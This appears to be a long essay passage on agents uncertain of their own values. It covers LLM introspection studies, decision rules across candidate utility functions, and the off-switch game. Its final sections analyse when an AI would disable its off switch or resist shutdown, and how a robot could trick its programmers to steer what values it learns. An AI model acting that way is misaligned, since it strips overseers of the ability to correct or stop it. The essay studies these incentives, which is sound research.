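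Common sense explains very little of the fine-tuned models' accuracy in reporting their weights. Most people like high ceilings, and if fine-tuning had only partly removed that assumption, it would have affected both the choices and the reports. To test this, the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had the same common sense but had never seen the characters' choices. The original models' reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

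Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below the highest that Morris and colleagues found in people. The training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not chosen, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal. The correlations for these characters rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The results for the new characters are weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model that uses common sense to choose Jean Valjean's cereal can guess the weights the same way.

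### Observing a decision or remembering a fact

A model that accurately reports what drives its choices might be observing how it makes a decision, or it might be recalling a fact stored during training, such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings." Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) accepts that the experiments had strong controls against guessing but repeats that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge. It argues that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own internal states as such, and that an accurate report isn't enough to show that the model does so.

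In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside the network to study how accurately a model reports what drives its choices. They trained the largest Qwen3 model they tested, with 32 billion parameters, on the same kind of choices but never on reports. Early in training, its choices matched the intended weights with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports matched the weights it was using with a correlation of only about 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore act on a set of preferences well before it can describe them accurately. Smaller models in the family learned to choose nearly as well but never reported their new preferences accurately.

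The researchers then trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on the choices of one new character. In each pair, the model that started from the early version reported its weights badly, and the one that started from the late version reported them well. The researchers measured how much each part of the added training contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contribution had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means the patterns are proportional. This suggests that an accurate report and the choice it describes share a cause. It doesn't show that the model observes its own decision process, because the same stored information could produce both the choice and the report.

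A more direct test of monitoring is to change a model's internal state and ask whether it notices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added patterns representing particular concepts, such as text in capital letters, to models' internal activity. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the added concept about 20% of the time under the best settings, an ability Lindsey called "highly unreliable".

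Singh and colleagues object that a model could succeed at this just by detecting that something is unusual. They added trials in which only the text of the prompt pushed a model towards a concept, with no interference inside the network. Four openly available models often reported interference in these trials too, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two cases. The researchers could not test the Claude models, so Lindsey's result may still reflect something more specific. Neither experiment tested whether models can report the weights behind a decision.

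Asking a model about its state may also change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, and compared the ratings with measurements of related internal activity. Where they found a significant positive relationship, the state before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings on average, while the state after it explained 13.6%. Asking for a rating shifted the measured state, and so did asking about the length of the previous answer. Nobody has shown that questions about decision weights have the same effect, but a model that reports its decision weights without making a choice may be in a different state than when it chooses.

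### Self-descriptions that fit other models as well

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran nine behavioural tests on models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and asked each model to predict its own behaviour. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed, across different subjects. The models' predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at only 0.04 when they were given a general description of the situation, and at 0.24 when they could see the exact test questions.

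But asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. The people in the experiments on homes and films knew their own weights better than observers did, but these models had no such advantage. Even with a record of its own past behaviour, a model predicted itself less well than an outside model with the same record did (0.19 against 0.28).

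Such a result would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since a description of one would then fit the others. The models did behave nearly alike on a test of ability, because they mostly found the same subjects hard. But in some tests of whether models followed a company's policies while carrying out tasks, up to about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, and the general self-predictions still correlated with behaviour at less than 0.1. The models were also biased in their own favour, predicting rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

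Training improves self-reports less reliably here than in the experiments on weights. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so they were partly describing how they used to behave. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other behaviours.

Predicting its own behaviour is harder for a model than reporting five listed weights, because it must also know how it will interpret a situation and act on its preferences. The experiments on weights show that some models partly know what drives certain choices, and that training can improve this knowledge. But a model that can report how much Macbeth cares about ceiling height may still be wrong about whether it will give in to an insistent user.

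## How should an agent choose between utility functions that might be its own?

An agent may have studied her past choices and still be left with several candidate utility functions. The simplest rule treats them as a forecaster treats possible weather. She works out the expected utility of each act by each candidate, weights it by her credence in that candidate, and adds up the results:

$$V(A) = \sum_i p_i\,EU_i(A)$$

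Here $p_i$ is her credence that candidate $i$ is her own utility function, and $EU_i(A)$ is the expected utility of act $A$ according to that candidate. The rule is best known from the literature on moral uncertainty, where the candidates are moral theories and their numbers measure how strong the reasons are for each act. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord 2018) defends the rule for cases in which the theories' numbers are comparable, and it is the default view in *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020).

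Suppose Nora can spend a free summer sailing or writing a novel, and she is unsure which of two utility functions is hers. She has a credence of 0.6 in the first, which gives sailing a utility 1 higher than writing, and 0.4 in the second, which gives writing a utility 1 higher than sailing. Weighted by her credences, sailing is ahead by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If we multiply all of the second function's utilities by 10, it still ranks every act and gamble as before, but writing is now ahead by 4 − 0.6 = 3.4.

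The rule is incomplete because preferences don't fix the scale of a utility function. As with the walker's utilities, $kU + c$ represents the same preferences as $U$ for any positive $k$ and any $c$. Changing $c$ never affects which option the agent chooses, but changing $k$ can if the agent has more than one candidate utility function.

A reply to the forum question *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?* shows how much the choice of unit can matter. In its example, someone thinks a human life is equally likely to be worth the same as a chicken's or a million times as much. If a human life counts as 1 unit on both hypotheses, a chicken's life is worth about half a unit on average, so a human is worth about two chickens. If a chicken's life counts as 1 unit on both, a human is worth about 500,000 chickens.

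Another reply is to ask how much money one would pay to save a life under each hypothesis. That makes the dollar the unit, which works badly if one candidate utility function assigns almost no value to money. A dollar would still count as one unit for that candidate, so anything else it assigns high value to would get an enormous number and outweigh the other candidates.

### Taking the scale from the candidates

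Nora could instead use the candidates' own numbers to put them on a common scale. Suppose she has a third option, staying at home and decorating, and the utilities are as follows.

| Act | Candidate 1 (credence 0.6) | Candidate 2 (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Sailing | 10 | 0 |
| Writing | 4 | 10 |
| Decorating | 0 | 0 |

Suppose she multiplies candidate 2's utilities by $k$ before adding. Sailing scores 0.6 × 10 = 6, writing scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10$k$ = 2.4 + 4$k$, and decorating scores 0. She should therefore write if $k$ is above 0.9 and sail if it is below.

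*Range scaling*, which Ted Lockhart proposed for moral theories in 2000, gives every candidate the same range, meaning the distance from its worst act to its best. Both ranges are already 10, so $k$ = 1 and writing wins by 6.4 to 6. But under this method, losing an option that Nora was never going to take can change her choice. If her landlord forbids her to decorate, candidate 1's range shrinks to 6 while candidate 2's remains 10, so $k$ falls to 0.6 and sailing wins by 6 to 4.8.

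Range scaling also ignores everything between the two extremes. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a bounded form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in a theory that sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, and forbids all lying. Range scaling over everything she might ever do makes a lie as bad on the second theory as those ten billion lives are on the first. She therefore may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her credence in the second theory were 0.000001%.

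*Variance scaling*, which Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer, takes every act into account. It divides each candidate's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average. The standard deviations in the table are about 4.11 and 4.71, so $k$ is about 0.87 and sailing wins 6 to 5.89.

Their argument starts from a principle of "equal say", which requires theories with equal credence to have equal influence. A theory that rates all acts the same has no influence, so one could measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. If a theory's utilities for $n$ acts are treated as a point in $n$-dimensional space, the straight-line distance from that point to the line of indifferent theories is proportional to the standard deviation of the utilities, so equal influence means equal variance. Other measures of distance lead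 to other rules, including range scaling. A second argument, based on how much a theory could expect to gain from a little extra credence, also supports equalizing variance.

The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out a defect in variance scaling that range scaling avoids, which is that listing the same option twice can change the result. If Nora lists decorating in blue and decorating in green as two acts, each worth 0 under both candidates, the standard deviations become 4.09 and 4.33, $k$ becomes about 0.945, and writing wins by 6.18 to 6. She could avoid this by giving each act a weight and making duplicates share one, but then she needs a reason for those weights. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the probabilities the agent would have given her possible options before she had any evidence, but few people could say what these were.

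Both methods can also make an agent's choices cyclic if she sets the scale afresh for each choice. When only two acts are available, either method makes every disagreement the same size, so she chooses the act favored by the candidates with more total credence. Suppose she has three equally probable candidates. The first ranks tea above coffee above water, the second coffee above water above tea, and the third water above tea above coffee. She will choose tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea, because two of the three candidates favor each choice. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every scaling method of this type produces such cycles. They therefore want to set the scale once, over all the decisions she might face. They admit that this is much harder to apply, but they are looking for a standard of correct choice, even if no one can follow it in practice.

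### Doing without a common scale

Nora could act on the candidate she thinks most probable, an approach moral philosophers call My Favourite Theory. She would then go sailing, however the candidates are rescaled. But suppose she notices that candidate 1 comes in two versions, one for people who like to race and one for people who like to cruise, which agree about this summer. If she gives each a credence of 0.3, candidate 2 becomes the most probable at 0.4, and she should write instead. Her choice changes only because she has divided the possibilities more finely. The credence-weighted sum doesn't have this problem, because two identical candidates with credences of 0.3 contribute as much as one with 0.6.

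Gustafsson also objects, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, that over a sequence of choices the rule can do worse by the standards of every theory the agent takes seriously. Suppose Nora's two candidates are equally probable today, and by tomorrow one will be slightly more probable, with an even chance for each. She can then choose an act that gains 1 by the more probable candidate's measure and loses 10 by the other's. If she always follows the more probable candidate, her plan has an expected value of (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5 by each candidate's measure, whereas declining the act would be worth 0 by both. According to Gustafsson, the problem extends to other approaches that avoid comparing theories' values, including variance scaling.

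Voting uses only each candidate's ranking of the acts. If votes are proportional to credence, sailing beats writing by 60 to 40. It would win by the same margin if candidate 1 valued writing at 9.99 instead of 4, so voting discards information that Nora has. With three candidates, majority voting can also produce the cycle of tea, coffee and water. The Borda count, which gives an act a point for each act it beats and half a point for each tie, avoids cycles while the list of acts stays fixed. Here it gives sailing and writing 1.4 points each, but listing two colours of paint as separate acts breaks the tie in favour of writing.

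In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom (2009) proposed an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain before they vote, so a minority can concede most issues in return for getting its way on the few it cares about most. For example, someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism might live selfishly but give part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival. To stop the majority from winning everything, Bostrom has the delegates believe that an act's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, though in fact the act with the most votes always wins. He called the model a metaphor and admitted that it was under-determined, since it doesn't specify what deal the delegates will reach. A later working paper, *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty*, develops a specific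 version of the voting procedure.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the voting and use a standard solution to bargaining problems, which John Nash published in 1950. Each candidate $i$ has a *disagreement point* $d_i$, which is the utility it would get if there were no deal. Among the acts and lotteries that leave no candidate below its disagreement point, the agent chooses the one that maximises

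$$\prod_i \bigl(EU_i(A) - d_i\bigr)^{p_i}$$

Multiplying candidate 2's utilities by 10, including its disagreement point, multiplies every product by $10^{0.4}$, so the ranking stays the same. Splitting a candidate into identical copies doesn't change the ranking either.

If Nora sets each disagreement point at the candidate's worst act, both points are 0. The best option is then a lottery with a one-third chance of sailing and a two-thirds chance of writing. But neither candidate would ever pick decorating, so she might leave it out when finding the worst act. Candidate 1's disagreement point then rises to 4, and the best lottery has a 60% chance of sailing. When people negotiate, there is usually a fact about what happens if they fail to agree, but there is no such fact about Nora's candidates. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that the bargaining is only metaphorical and that nothing obvious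 fixes the disagreement point.

Bargaining favours compromise, but this may be less of an advantage than it seems. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a donor torn between charities for the poor and for animals. If each theory's value rises in proportion to the money spent, maximising the weighted sum generally means giving everything to one cause, whereas bargaining can divide the money. But under bargaining, a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole budget ranks just as highly as dividing it, and they doubt that people who want to divide their donations would consider the two equally good.

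The result of bargaining can also depend on whether the agent takes her decisions together or one at a time. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, two equally probable theories disagree about two issues, and each theory treats a different issue as much more important. Bargaining over both issues at once settles each issue in favor of the theory that treats it as the more important of the two, but bargaining over them separately amounts to tossing a fair coin for each. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that the weighted sum with a suitable scaling method was better than bargaining. In the version published in 2024, they call the choice between the two an open question.

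### From what is right to what one wants

All these rules come from work on morality or on groups of people, and some of the arguments for them are weaker when the question is what one person wants. For example, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues motivate the principle of equal say by the need to stay neutral between moral theories, and they already face the objection that one can treat a person unfairly but not a theory. The objection seems stronger in Nora's case, because if one candidate is hers, she has no reason to be fair to the other. She may want to guard against being wrong about which one is hers, but for that she would need to know how much she stands to lose in each case, and equal say doesn't measure that.

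Whether there is a fact about $k$ depends on what utilities are. If they measure the strength of desires in Nora's head, then $k$ is a fact about her. It compares how much she would mind losing the novel if candidate 2 is right with how much she would mind losing the sea if candidate 1 is right. Because the same person would have either desire, she can compare them using common measures such as effort or disappointment. Two moral theories need not share any such measure. But if utilities only summarise preferences, neither candidate contains any information about $k$, and comparing the candidates is just as hard as comparing moral theories.

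The objections based on consistency carry over in full. It is as odd for Nora's summer to depend on how finely she divides her candidates, or on two colours of paint, as it would be for her duties to depend on these. But one of Bostrom's difficulties disappears. Many moral theories are hard to fit into the formula because they say that one should not always maximise expected utility, whereas every candidate here is a utility function by definition.

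Fanaticism, where an improbable theory with huge stakes determines every choice, also seems less of a worry. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who is almost sure that insects feel nothing, but devotes her life to them because there are about $10^{19}$ of them. Nothing in her past behaviour counts against the theory that insects matter. But if Nora wanted to write a novel a million times more than anything else, she would probably have started by now, so the fact that she hasn't is evidence against that utility function.

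### When a candidate has no value for an outcome

So far, each candidate utility function has assigned a number to every outcome. Wei Dai asks what to do when a utility function returns "I don't know" for some of them. Suppose an act leads to an outcome worth 10 with probability 0.9, and otherwise to one with no defined value. The act's expected utility is then undefined, however small the probability of the second outcome. The credence-weighted sum across candidates is undefined too, even if every other candidate assigns a value to every outcome.

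It seems better to use a variable $x$ for the missing value and check whether it affects the choice than to leave out the missing term or the incomplete candidate. The act above is worth 9 + 0.1$x$, so it beats a safe act worth 8 whenever $x$ is above −10. If the agent is sure that the outcome can't be that bad, she can choose without giving it a value. Leaving out the term would treat the outcome as worth 0, which is an arbitrary point on the scale. Leaving out the candidate would give the others all the influence over the outcomes it is undecided about.

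This method fails when she can put no limit on $x$, as could well happen in Dai's example of unimaginably large populations. Scaling may fail too, because the best or worst outcome could be one of those without a value. MacAskill and colleagues recommend using different rules for different theories, depending on how much information each provides. Some theories measure the gaps between options, some only rank the options, and some leave certain pairs unranked. If a candidate utility function leaves pairs unranked, she may have to accept that several acts are permissible and none is best.

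*Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans* also mentions a worse version, in which the function returns an essentially random number for unfamiliar outcomes when it should return "I don't know". An agent can look for missing values, but a random one looks the same as a real one. She might notice it if her answer changed each time she considered the outcome afresh.

### Unknown or unsettled?

Nora's credence of 0.6 only makes sense if there is a fact about which candidate is hers. Yudkowsky, in an article on AI also called *Moral uncertainty*, argues that uncertainty about a utility function works as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it. He imagines an agent for which a cake is worth 8 euros if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 euros if he didn't. It has a reason to study history. (It also has no problem of scale, because its builder has measured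 both possibilities in euros.)

If its utility function depends instead on a coin that someone tossed inside a sealed box and then blew up, the agent can never learn the result. It will act exactly as if it had one fixed utility function, the average of the two:

$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}U_{\text{heads}} + \tfrac{1}{2}U_{\text{tails}}$$

There is a fact about how the coin landed, but it makes no difference to anything the agent does.

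People's values may be unsettled even when they have all the relevant information. Suppose Nora had heard every argument and remembered every summer of her life, and there were 100 equally good ways for her to think it over. If 60 of them led her to favour sailing and 40 led her to favour writing, 0.6 would describe how her answers vary. It would not be a credence, because there would be nothing left for her to be right or wrong about.

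What Nora should do depends on which reading is right. If one candidate really is her utility function, better evidence about herself could improve her choice, and the credence-weighted sum is a sensible way to allow for error, provided that $k$ has a true value she can estimate. If her values are unsettled, she can't settle the choice between sailing and writing by gathering more evidence. The weights and the scale are then partly up to her, and in choosing them she is deciding what to care about. She could choose a compromise, but it would not be a mistake to commit to either candidate instead.

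She can rule out decorating on both readings, since both candidate utility functions rank it below writing. If there is a fact to find, she doesn't need exact utilities to choose between the other two options; with her present credences, she only has to judge whether $k$ is above or below 0.9.

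## When should an agent learn about its own values, or defer, before it acts?

Nora may be able to find out which candidate utility function is hers before she chooses between sailing and writing. Suppose $k$ = 1, so writing is worth 6.4 to her and sailing 6. If she found out first, she would sail if it was candidate 1 and write if it was candidate 2, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10. The knowledge is therefore worth 10 − 6.4 = 3.6 to her. For other values of $k$, it is worth 4$k$ or 3.6, whichever is smaller. She needs to know the scale $k$ to decide how much to give up for the knowledge, but she should accept it if it is free, because it is worth something for every positive $k$.

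### Why free information helps

The statistician I. J. Good published a general proof in 1967, although Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that Janina Hosiasson had already proved the result in 1931. Let $E_1, E_2, \dots$ be the things an agent might learn, exactly one of which is true. Let $EU(A \mid E_k)$ be the expected utility of act $A$ once she has learned $E_k$. If she chooses now, the best she can expect is

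$$\max_A \sum_k P(E_k)\,EU(A \mid E_k)$$

If she learns first, she can pick the best act for each thing she might learn, so she can expect

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_A EU(A \mid E_k)$$

Call the act she would choose now $A^*$. After she learns $E_k$, the best act is at least as good as $A^*$, because $A^*$ is still one of her options. This holds for every $k$, so the second sum is at least as large as the first. It is strictly larger if she might learn something that would make another act better than $A^*$.

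The theorem is about averages, so true information can still mislead an agent in a particular case. Suppose Nora can't find out for certain which candidate is hers, but a friend offers her a free weekend's sailing. She expects to enjoy it with probability 0.8 if candidate 1 is hers and 0.2 if candidate 2 is. If she sails all summer when she enjoys the weekend and writes when she doesn't, her expected utility is 0.6 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4) + 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 = 8.48, compared with 6.4 otherwise. But there is an 8% chance that candidate 2 is hers and she enjoys the weekend anyway, in which case she will spend the summer sailing when she would have been better off writing.

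### When an agent should refuse free information

Good's proof assumes that the agent will respond rationally to what she learns and that her options will stay the same. It also assumes that acts and states are independent, and that learning does not change how good the outcomes are. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes cases that break these assumptions. For example, someone who wants to read a crime novel for the suspense should turn down a summary that names the villain. Learning about one's own tastes could similarly make an outcome worse if watching oneself for signs of enjoyment makes a party less enjoyable.

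Another of the post's cases involves ignorance of oneself. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if she had no evidence about them, and has put a dollar in that box. The agent doesn't know which box it is, but she can expect to get the dollar if she takes one without seeking evidence. Someone then offers her a note that has a 90% chance of naming the right box. If she reads it, she will follow it, and her expected winnings will fall to 90 cents. A causal decision theorist should therefore not read the note.

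Evidential decision theory (EDT) can recommend refusing information in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this offer into account. Once the agent knows what is in the box, even EDT recommends taking both boxes, since the transparent box always adds $1,000. With the 90% accurate predictor from before, looking therefore has an expected value of $101,000, compared with $900,000 for taking only the opaque box without looking. Ahmed and Salow conclude in *Don't Look Now* that Good's theorem may be false. They instead advise making one's act depend on the answer to a question, and looking first only when that is a way to do so.

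Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires if they follow the plausible decision theories for such agents. Nora's case for taking the free weekend therefore depends on her having definite credences in her candidates. But none of these exceptions gives her much reason to refuse it, because nobody has placed bets on whether she will go, and a weekend at sea won't spoil a summer of sailing.

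### Keeping options open and trying things out

An agent who expects to learn about her tastes has a reason to keep several options available until she does. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and one item from that set later. Someone might prefer a restaurant that serves both salad and steak to one that serves only salad and to one that serves only steak. If she already knew which dish she would want, the other would add nothing. Kreps gave conditions under which such a person chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. The value of a menu $M$ is then

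$$V(M) = \sum_s p_s \max_{x \in M} u_s(x)$$

where $p_s$ is the probability that she will have taste $s$ and $u_s(x)$ is the utility of dish $x$ if she does. Suppose she has two equally probable tastes. With one, salad is worth 8 and steak 4, and with the other, salad is worth 3 and steak 9. The salad restaurant is worth 5.5 to her, the steak restaurant 6.5, and the restaurant with both 8.5. She should give up as much as 2 units of utility to keep both dishes available.

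Her choice of restaurant doesn't reveal how likely she thinks each taste is. The choice depends only on the product of $p_s$ and $u_s$, so she may want steak on the menu because she will probably prefer it or because she would be very disappointed if she couldn't have it. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that standard models can't separate beliefs from tastes, which is the scale problem again. The diner can also overlook a taste that she will turn out to have, and then she will keep too few options open.

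When the agent can't learn her tastes by waiting, she may have to try an option to find out. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding 2008) takes up an approach that the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced in the 1970s. An option's *adaptive utility* is the sum of the utilities that the agent's candidate utility functions assign to it, each weighted by her credence in that function. If she faces a single decision, she should maximise adaptive utility. But over several decisions her credences can change, so an option that looks worse today may be worth trying because she will learn about her tastes from it.

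In one of Houlding's examples, a woman choosing her lunch has often eaten apples but never tasted a banana. Suppose an apple is worth 5 to her, and a banana is worth 8 with probability $q$ and 2 otherwise. If $q$ = 0.4, the banana's expected utility is 4.4, so she should choose the apple if she is buying only one lunch. Now suppose she will buy lunch twice and will learn from one banana whether she likes them.

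- Two apples are worth 5 + 5 = 10.
- If she tries the banana first, she can have another if she liked it and an apple if she didn't. This is worth 4.4 + (0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5) = 10.6.

She should therefore begin with the banana. If she will buy $n$ lunches, the banana is worth trying whenever her credence $q$ is above $1/(n+1)$. This threshold is a half for one lunch and a tenth for nine. This is why Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe early exploration as an investment that yields information.

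The calculation assumes her taste stays the same. Cyert and DeGroot argued that learning about preferences could explain fads, since people might drop a product after finding out they like it less than they expected. Houlding thinks it more likely that their tastes have changed. If her taste might change too, she learns less from one banana about how much she would enjoy bananas at later lunches, so she should be less willing to give up an apple to try one.

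### Experiences that change what one values

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices don't fit this approach. Someone who has never tasted durian can't know what it is like, and Paul thinks the same is true of having a first child. If the value of such an experience depends on what it is like, a person can't assign it a utility beforehand. Becoming a parent may also change her values, such as how much she cares about her career or free time. The banana strategy doesn't help here, because she can't try being a parent for a week and then go back to her old life.

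The usual reply to the first difficulty, defended by Pettigrew and others, is that she needs only credences about the utility. She can form these from what other parents report, just as someone who likes red and green grapes can expect to like yellow ones. Suppose a childless life is worth 6 to her, and she thinks life with a child would be worth 9 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3. The expected utility of having a child is then 6.6. Paul objects that relying on reports about other people means she is no longer deciding from her own point of view. This objection has some force for someone who wants the decision to express who she is. But it doesn't show that she can't assign an expected utility to having a child, and most people already rely on what others tell them when choosing a career or a city.

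Credences alone don't settle what to do if her values will change. Suppose that by her present values, life with a child would be worth only 4. A simple formal model gives weight $\alpha$ to her present values and the rest to the values she would have later:

$$V = (1-\alpha)\,U_{\text{later}} + \alpha\,U_{\text{now}}$$

With the numbers above, having a child is worth 6.6(1 − $\alpha$) + 4$\alpha$, which is more than 6 only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.23. If she were certain that her later self would value it at 9, the threshold would be 0.6. Pettigrew has proposed a more general model that weights past, present and future selves. Such models assume a common scale for all these selves, and the agent must still choose the weights. Paul replies that she chooses them from the standpoint of her present self, and that her later self might have chosen different ones. More information about parenthood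 could improve her estimate of $U_{\text{later}}$, but it wouldn't determine how much weight that later self deserves.

### Letting someone else decide

An agent that is unsure of its utility function may be able to ask someone who knows it better. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose designers want it to maximise a person's utility but can't write that utility down for it, so the robot is unsure of its own objective. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait while the person either allows it or switches the robot off. Switching off has a utility of 0.

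Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.6 that the act is worth +10 and 0.4 that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person knows which it is, she will allow the act only if it is good, so waiting for her decision has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other options if the person is rational, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the act might be either good or bad. This closely resembles Good's theorem, because the person's decision gives the robot information about whether the act is good. A power cut that stopped the robot at random would provide no such information, so the robot would have no reason to remain exposed to one.

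People make mistakes, though. Suppose the person allows a bad act with probability $e$ and stops a good one with the same probability. If $p$ is the robot's credence that the act is good, the expected utility of asking is

$$10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10p - 10e$$

With $p$ = 0.6, asking is worth 6 − 10$e$, which is better than acting at once only if $e$ is below 0.4. In general, acting at once is worth 20$p$ − 10, so asking is better by 10(1 − $p$ − $e$). When acting looks better than switching off, the robot should ask only if the person is less likely to be wrong than its own best guess is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because it knows roughly what it should do and the toddler's decision would be little evidence of whether it was driving badly.

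In their model, an imperfect human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She misjudges an act worth $+u$ or $-u$ with probability $1/(1+\exp(u/\beta))$, where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. Someone who errs 1% of the time when $u$ is 10 errs about 39% of the time when $u$ is 1. The robot in the example would gain a great deal by asking her about the first act and almost nothing by asking about the second. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) instead models an irrational human by giving her a random utility function. It also stresses that the game applies to any agent that can leave a decision to a human, such as a patient who asks her doctor to choose a treatment.

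### What happens when the agent becomes confident

Once the robot's credence reaches 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10$e$. Asking is then better only if the person errs less than 1% of the time, and even a perfect overseer would add only 0.1. This shrinking benefit is the core of an objection that Yudkowsky calls the problem of *fully updated deference*. A robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to learn about it by observing them, but once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to let them overrule it. The robot also doesn't have to learn through the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide whether to act.

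If the robot's confidence matches the facts, this does little harm. When an overseer who is wrong 5% of the time overrules a robot that is wrong 1% of the time, she will usually regret it by her own standards. The danger is that the robot may be overconfident. Suppose its credence should be 0.6 but is 0.99, and $e$ is 0.05. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and asking 9.4, so it acts. In fact acting is worth 2 and asking 5.5. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) makes a related criticism, describing cases in which a programmer's error in specifying the possible reward functions removes a robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. An off switch is most useful when the designers have made a mistake, but that mistake may also cause the robot to ignore the switch.

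A robot and a person who want the same thing can also disagree because they know different things. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a generalisation of the off-switch game by Garber and colleagues (2025), in which private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. For example, a robot that has seen a collapsed bridge may expect a person who hasn't seen it to cancel a necessary detour. Her decision would be reasonable given what she knows, but the robot would see it as an error. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Sven Neth (2025) objects that an AI agent might not value learning, and that even one that does might not be certain of learning people's actual preferences. The first objection applies to agents that Good's theorem doesn't cover, such as those that don't maximise expected utility.

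Designers can't solve this just by making the robot more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence warrants is easier to correct but produces less value, and that this loss grows when the robot has more acts to choose from. *The Veto Variable* (2026) otherwise treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, but accepts that uncertainty about the goal can give the agent an incentive to allow override. It concludes that deference then depends on the agent's calibration, the human's rationality, and the agent's other sources of the same information. *The Oversight Game* mentions a different approach by Nayebi (2025), which puts the agent's objectives in a strict order of priority and so doesn't rely on uncertainty about preferences.

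The same comparison of error rates applies when people ask for advice about themselves. In the experiments on homes and films, people knew their own weights better than observers did, so Nora should probably not let a stranger choose her summer. An old friend who remembers how she felt after previous summers might be worth asking. The language models that Blandfort and Pawar tested would have more to gain from a second opinion, because outside models could predict them better than they could predict themselves.

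### Steering what one learns

An agent that will act on whatever values it learns may try to influence what it learns. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrated this with a problem he called *cake or death*. A robot thinks it equally likely that it ought to produce cakes or that it ought to produce deaths, and it can produce either one cake or three deaths. Suppose it scores each future by the values it would hold in that future. If it asks its programmers an honest question and expects either answer with equal probability, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Tricking them into answering "deaths" would be worth 3, so the robot would choose the trick if it could, even though it would learn nothing about what it ought to do.

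A robot that treated its values as a fact to discover would not make this mistake. It would know that the programmers would have said "deaths" whichever answer was true, so its credence in each would stay at one half. Three deaths would then have an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and it would rather ask honestly. The trick looks attractive only if the robot's design makes whatever values it ends up with correct by definition, however it got them.

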